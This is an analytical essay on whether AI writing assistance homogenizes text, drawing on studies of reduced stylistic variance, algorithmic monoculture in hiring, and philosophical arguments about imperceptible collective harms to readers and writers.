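People read application essays to learn about the writer, so their enjoyment hardly matters. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, readers' impressions of different writers became more similar, so AI help could make applicants harder to distinguish even if every essay improved.

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in 2026. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that the variance of a combined score for writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, depending on the dataset and model. There were exceptions, such as when Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts and the variance rose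 from 0.0090 to 0.0111. All three models are several generations old.

Sourati and colleagues then took texts by people whose traits they knew from other sources, trained classifiers to predict those traits from the original texts, and applied them to AI-edited versions. The table shows the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The last column gives the share of the classifiers' advantage over chance that editing removed.

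| Trait | Original texts | AI-edited texts | Chance | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The average drop of about 6 points is more substantial than it looks because the classifiers had only a small advantage to begin with. After GPT-3.5 edited the texts, the classifiers also erred in particular directions, more often labeling the writers as older, male and Democratic.

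Some of this loss may come from the method. A classifier trained on unedited writing may fail on edited writing because the style has changed, even if the edited text still contains usable clues. Training new classifiers on edited texts would show how much information is gone. The experiment also had no human judges, so it doesn't show that an admissions officer or a recruiter would find applicants harder to tell apart. Sourati and colleagues add that losing these clues has benefits, since they can be used for surveillance and discrimination, but also costs, such as missed signs of depression.

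A fall in variance doesn't necessarily mean that a reader learns less. Suppose an essay's score is the sum of the applicant's ability and luck, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1. The score's correlation with ability is 1/√2, or 0.71. If AI editing halves every difference between essays, variance falls by 75%, but the ranking of applicants and the correlation stay the same. If editing halves only the differences that come from ability, variance falls by 37.5%, but the correlation drops to 0.45. The size of the fall in variance therefore isn't enough to infer the harm to applicants.

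### Better choices for each firm, a worse result for both

An applicant may have good reason to use AI even if its use leaves applicants as a group worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this kind of collective loss can occur even when a shared tool is more accurate than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Human evaluators make mistakes independently, but firms that both use the algorithm make the same mistakes.

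The following numbers come from the Mallows model, one of the ranking models they use, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
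|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they average 6.18, compared with 6.21 when both use their own evaluators. They do worse because the firm hiring second loses an independent opinion. If the algorithm underrates the best candidate, it does so for both firms. The best candidate goes unhired 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm, compared with 11.6% when they use separate evaluators.

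Kleinberg and Raghavan's main theorem has two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the other firm's ranking is less accurate. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm would rationally adopt, even though both would be better off if neither did.

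Not every shared algorithm has this effect. An algorithm that is much more accurate than people helps both firms, and under another standard ranking model, sharing makes no difference. The loss can also be small, about 0.5% in the table above and about 4% in an example from Kleinberg and Raghavan. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

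The monoculture model applies to writing only where a second copy is worth less than the first. Two firms can't hire the same person, and two laboratories gain little from pursuing the same idea. But two readers can enjoy the same story without either losing anything. Monoculture is therefore a good model of harm to researchers and competing applicants, but a poor model of harm to readers who each want one good story.

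Homogenization may harm later writers who draw on earlier work, even if no single reader notices it. Suppose 100 writers each pick an idea at random. If they choose from 1,000 equally likely ideas, they will produce about 95 different ones. If they all use a model that offers the same ten, they will produce ten. Later writers who want to combine two existing ideas will have about 4,500 pairs to choose from in the first case and 45 in the second. Most of the missing pairs would probably be worthless, and nobody has measured how many good ones a culture loses this way. But any loss would fall on later writers and their readers, who may never know which ideas the earlier writers passed over.

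### Small changes that add up

Another problem with inferring step 4 from premise 3 is that rating experiments compare single texts, while step 4 is about everything a person reads over years. Changes too small to detect one at a time can still add up.

The best-known example of undetectable steps adding up to a harm is the harmless torturers, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Nefsky's *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* presents a version in which a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand settings, and a thousand people each turn the dial up by one notch. The victim can't feel the difference any single notch makes, so each torturer can say, "my turn made no difference." But by the end the victim is in agony.

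Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that an electric current cannot go from painless to painful without the victim feeling a difference at some step. A victim asked "are you in pain?" at every setting would answer "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so the answer must change somewhere, and the victim must feel a difference there. Kagan adds that someone may miss a small difference between neighboring settings but notice it when comparing each of them with a third, such as no current at all. The same could be true of readers. Someone who sees no difference between this year's novels and last year's might see one after comparing both with novels from 2019.

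In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) reports that critics, including Nefsky, have objected that arguments like Kagan's depend on people's reports being reliable or on disputed views about vagueness. Elga's argument avoids both by comparing two lotteries, one that gives the victim a random setting from 0 to 999 and one that gives a random setting from 1 to 1,000.

If we pair the tickets in order, every ticket in the second lottery is one notch higher than its partner in the first. If no notch ever made the victim worse off, the second lottery couldn't be worse. But both lotteries give the same chance of each setting from 1 to 999. They differ only in that the second replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of no current with a one-in-a-thousand chance of agony. The second is plainly worse, so at least one notch must make the victim worse off, even if the victim can't tell which.

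The same reasoning would apply to a library whose thousand books are replaced, one at a time, with books that resemble each other. If the final library is much worse for the reader than the original, at least one replacement made it worse, whether or not the reader noticed. Step 4 therefore doesn't follow from premise 3 when premise 3 is based on what readers notice.

### Where the comparison with pain fails

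Elga's argument depends on the last setting being much worse than the first. Nobody disputes this in the torture case, but the two sides disagree about whether the uniform library is much worse for its reader. If the reader becomes bored, the loss is no longer unnoticed. If the reader never becomes bored, and only experience matters, it is hard to say what has gone wrong. The harmless torturers case shows that undetected steps can add up to a harm, but it doesn't show that the steps toward a uniform library do.

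Another difference is that turning the dial never benefits the victim, while an AI-assisted story may be better written than the one it replaces. Each replacement could bring a small improvement that the reader notices and a small loss of variety that the reader doesn't, and the combined effect could be good or bad.

A missing text also differs from a faint pain. Shrader-Frechette (1987) criticizes Parfit's arguments for treating pain as the standard example of harm. Pain is something a person feels, so an increase in pain that nobody could ever feel is a puzzling idea. Kagan finds imperceptible harms easier to accept if well-being includes more than experience, for example if having a wide choice of books is good for a person whether or not it affects how they feel. Someone who thinks only experience matters has to look for the harm elsewhere.

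### Readers who never meet the book they would have loved

A reader can be worse off without noticing, because they miss an experience they would otherwise have had. Suppose a novelist gives up because sales have fallen, and the unwritten book would have been a certain reader's favorite of the decade. The reader enjoys other books and doesn't notice the loss, but has less pleasure than they would have had, and so is worse off even if only experience matters. Premise 2 is therefore false, because the loss comes from a text the reader did not read. This argument doesn't require a belief in imperceptible pain, since the reader would easily have felt the missing pleasure.

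Kagan's example of a shop that orders 25 more chickens only after selling 25 fits this loss better than the torturers do. Most purchases have no effect, but one has a large effect. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase will trigger the order should expect each one to cause, on average, about one chicken's suffering. Similarly, one lost sale may decide whether the novelist continues, while most make no difference. A single missing book also makes no difference to most readers, who would never have opened it, but a large difference to a few.

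Average ratings can rise even when readers with unusual tastes lose. Suppose 950 of 1,000 readers like a common kind of story and gain 0.3 points of enjoyment each from AI help. The other 50 have unusual tastes and lose 4 points each because nobody now writes for them. The total gain is 285 points and the total loss is 200, so average enjoyment goes up. Premise 3 is about "any one" reader's text, but the experiments that support it establish only an average effect. To test it properly, researchers would need to follow readers with unusual tastes separately.

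The size of the loss depends on what the reader finds instead, and it is almost nothing if another book would please them nearly as much. The study of AI blind spots described earlier suggests that ideas outside AI's usual range are not generally worse, but it doesn't show that particular readers would have preferred them.

The argument's last step, from "no reader is worse off" to "no harm," also relies on a principle that some philosophers reject. In a talk about policies that affect which people will exist, Parfit argued that an effect can be just as bad even if it is worse for nobody. A narrower literary culture would partly affect people not yet born, who would have no other version of their lives to compare with their own. But Parfit's examples involve early deaths and a much lower quality of life, so they only weakly support a conclusion about repetitive fiction.

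### Three replies from a skeptic

A skeptic can object that any baseline for variety is arbitrary. Schools, editors and genre conventions narrowed human writing long before chatbots, and it is not obvious that writing in 2022 had the right amount of variety. Sourati and colleagues' historical data partly support this objection. The variance of writing complexity in research abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, though in local news it was rising slightly.

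Researchers can avoid choosing an ideal year by estimating what would have happened without AI. Sourati and colleagues estimate that the decline in variance among abstracts became nearly three times as steep after ChatGPT's release. Variance in Reddit stories and local news also fell relative to the earlier trend, but in local news the amount of AI text did not significantly predict later changes in variance. Such estimates can show how much AI changed writing, but not how much variety is enough.

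The skeptic can also expect variety to recover. Newer versions of Claude have largely stopped using the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen, and essays written with help from two models at once made points as diverse as those in unaided essays. Evidence from the book market is mixed. Among top-25 novels without AI text, the share that kept their place from one quarter to the next fell to about 28%, then recovered unevenly to about 62%, while AI-heavy books kept taking more of the places that opened up. Sourati and colleagues expect the narrowing to get worse because new models will train on text that earlier models influenced, though they did not test this. Even if models become more varied, that would not bring back novelists who have already changed careers.

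Finally, readers who want variety can look for it. Nearly 63% of the novels in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample contained no detected AI text, and these novels made up 73% of the top 5% by early sales. But without disclosure, a reader can't easily tell which books these are, and a short preview may not help. People also can't search for a kind of story they don't know is missing. And admissions officers can't look elsewhere, because they have to read the essays that applicants send.

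### What a metric can establish

Whether mode collapse is a defect depends partly on who it affects. If someone asks a chatbot for ten trip ideas and eight are the same, they can see that the answer is bad. A person who asks once and gets a good suggestion has no complaint, even if a million other people got the same one. Calling the collapse a defect in that case requires evidence that it harms others, such as the towns nobody visits or the visitors who crowd into one place.

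| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A model's outputs vary less than human ones | A metric, and human outputs for the same requests |
| Some of the missing outputs were good | A check of their correctness or quality |
| The outputs seem repetitive | People who have read several of them |
| Some readers are worse off | Satisfaction over months of reading, broken down by taste |
| Writers earn less | Sales records, and a similar market with little AI text |
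| Evaluators choose worse applicants | Their decisions, and how the people they chose later performed |
| Later writers have fewer ideas to use | A record of which ideas later works draw on |

A diversity metric can support only the first claim on its own, and only when people have answered the same requests as the model. Sourati and colleagues go a little further by using classifiers to test whether a text still carries information about its author, but nobody has shown that evaluators use that information or make worse choices without it. Chakrabarty and colleagues' sales data are direct evidence about writers' earnings, but they concern the number of AI books more than how similar the books are. The claim about later writers has the least evidence.

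Developers have more reason than individual writers to look for these effects. A writer who uses an AI idea changes almost nothing by adding one more similar story. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help bring about a result without making a difference to it, as long as its contribution is not superfluous, so even the writer may have some reason to care. A developer's training decision, by contrast, changes every story the model writes. But the annotators whose preferences guide training can't report what a displaced novelist loses, or a recruiter reading the two-hundredth similar letter. To learn about those losses, developers will have to measure variety across many users' requests, and then study the writers and evaluators directly.
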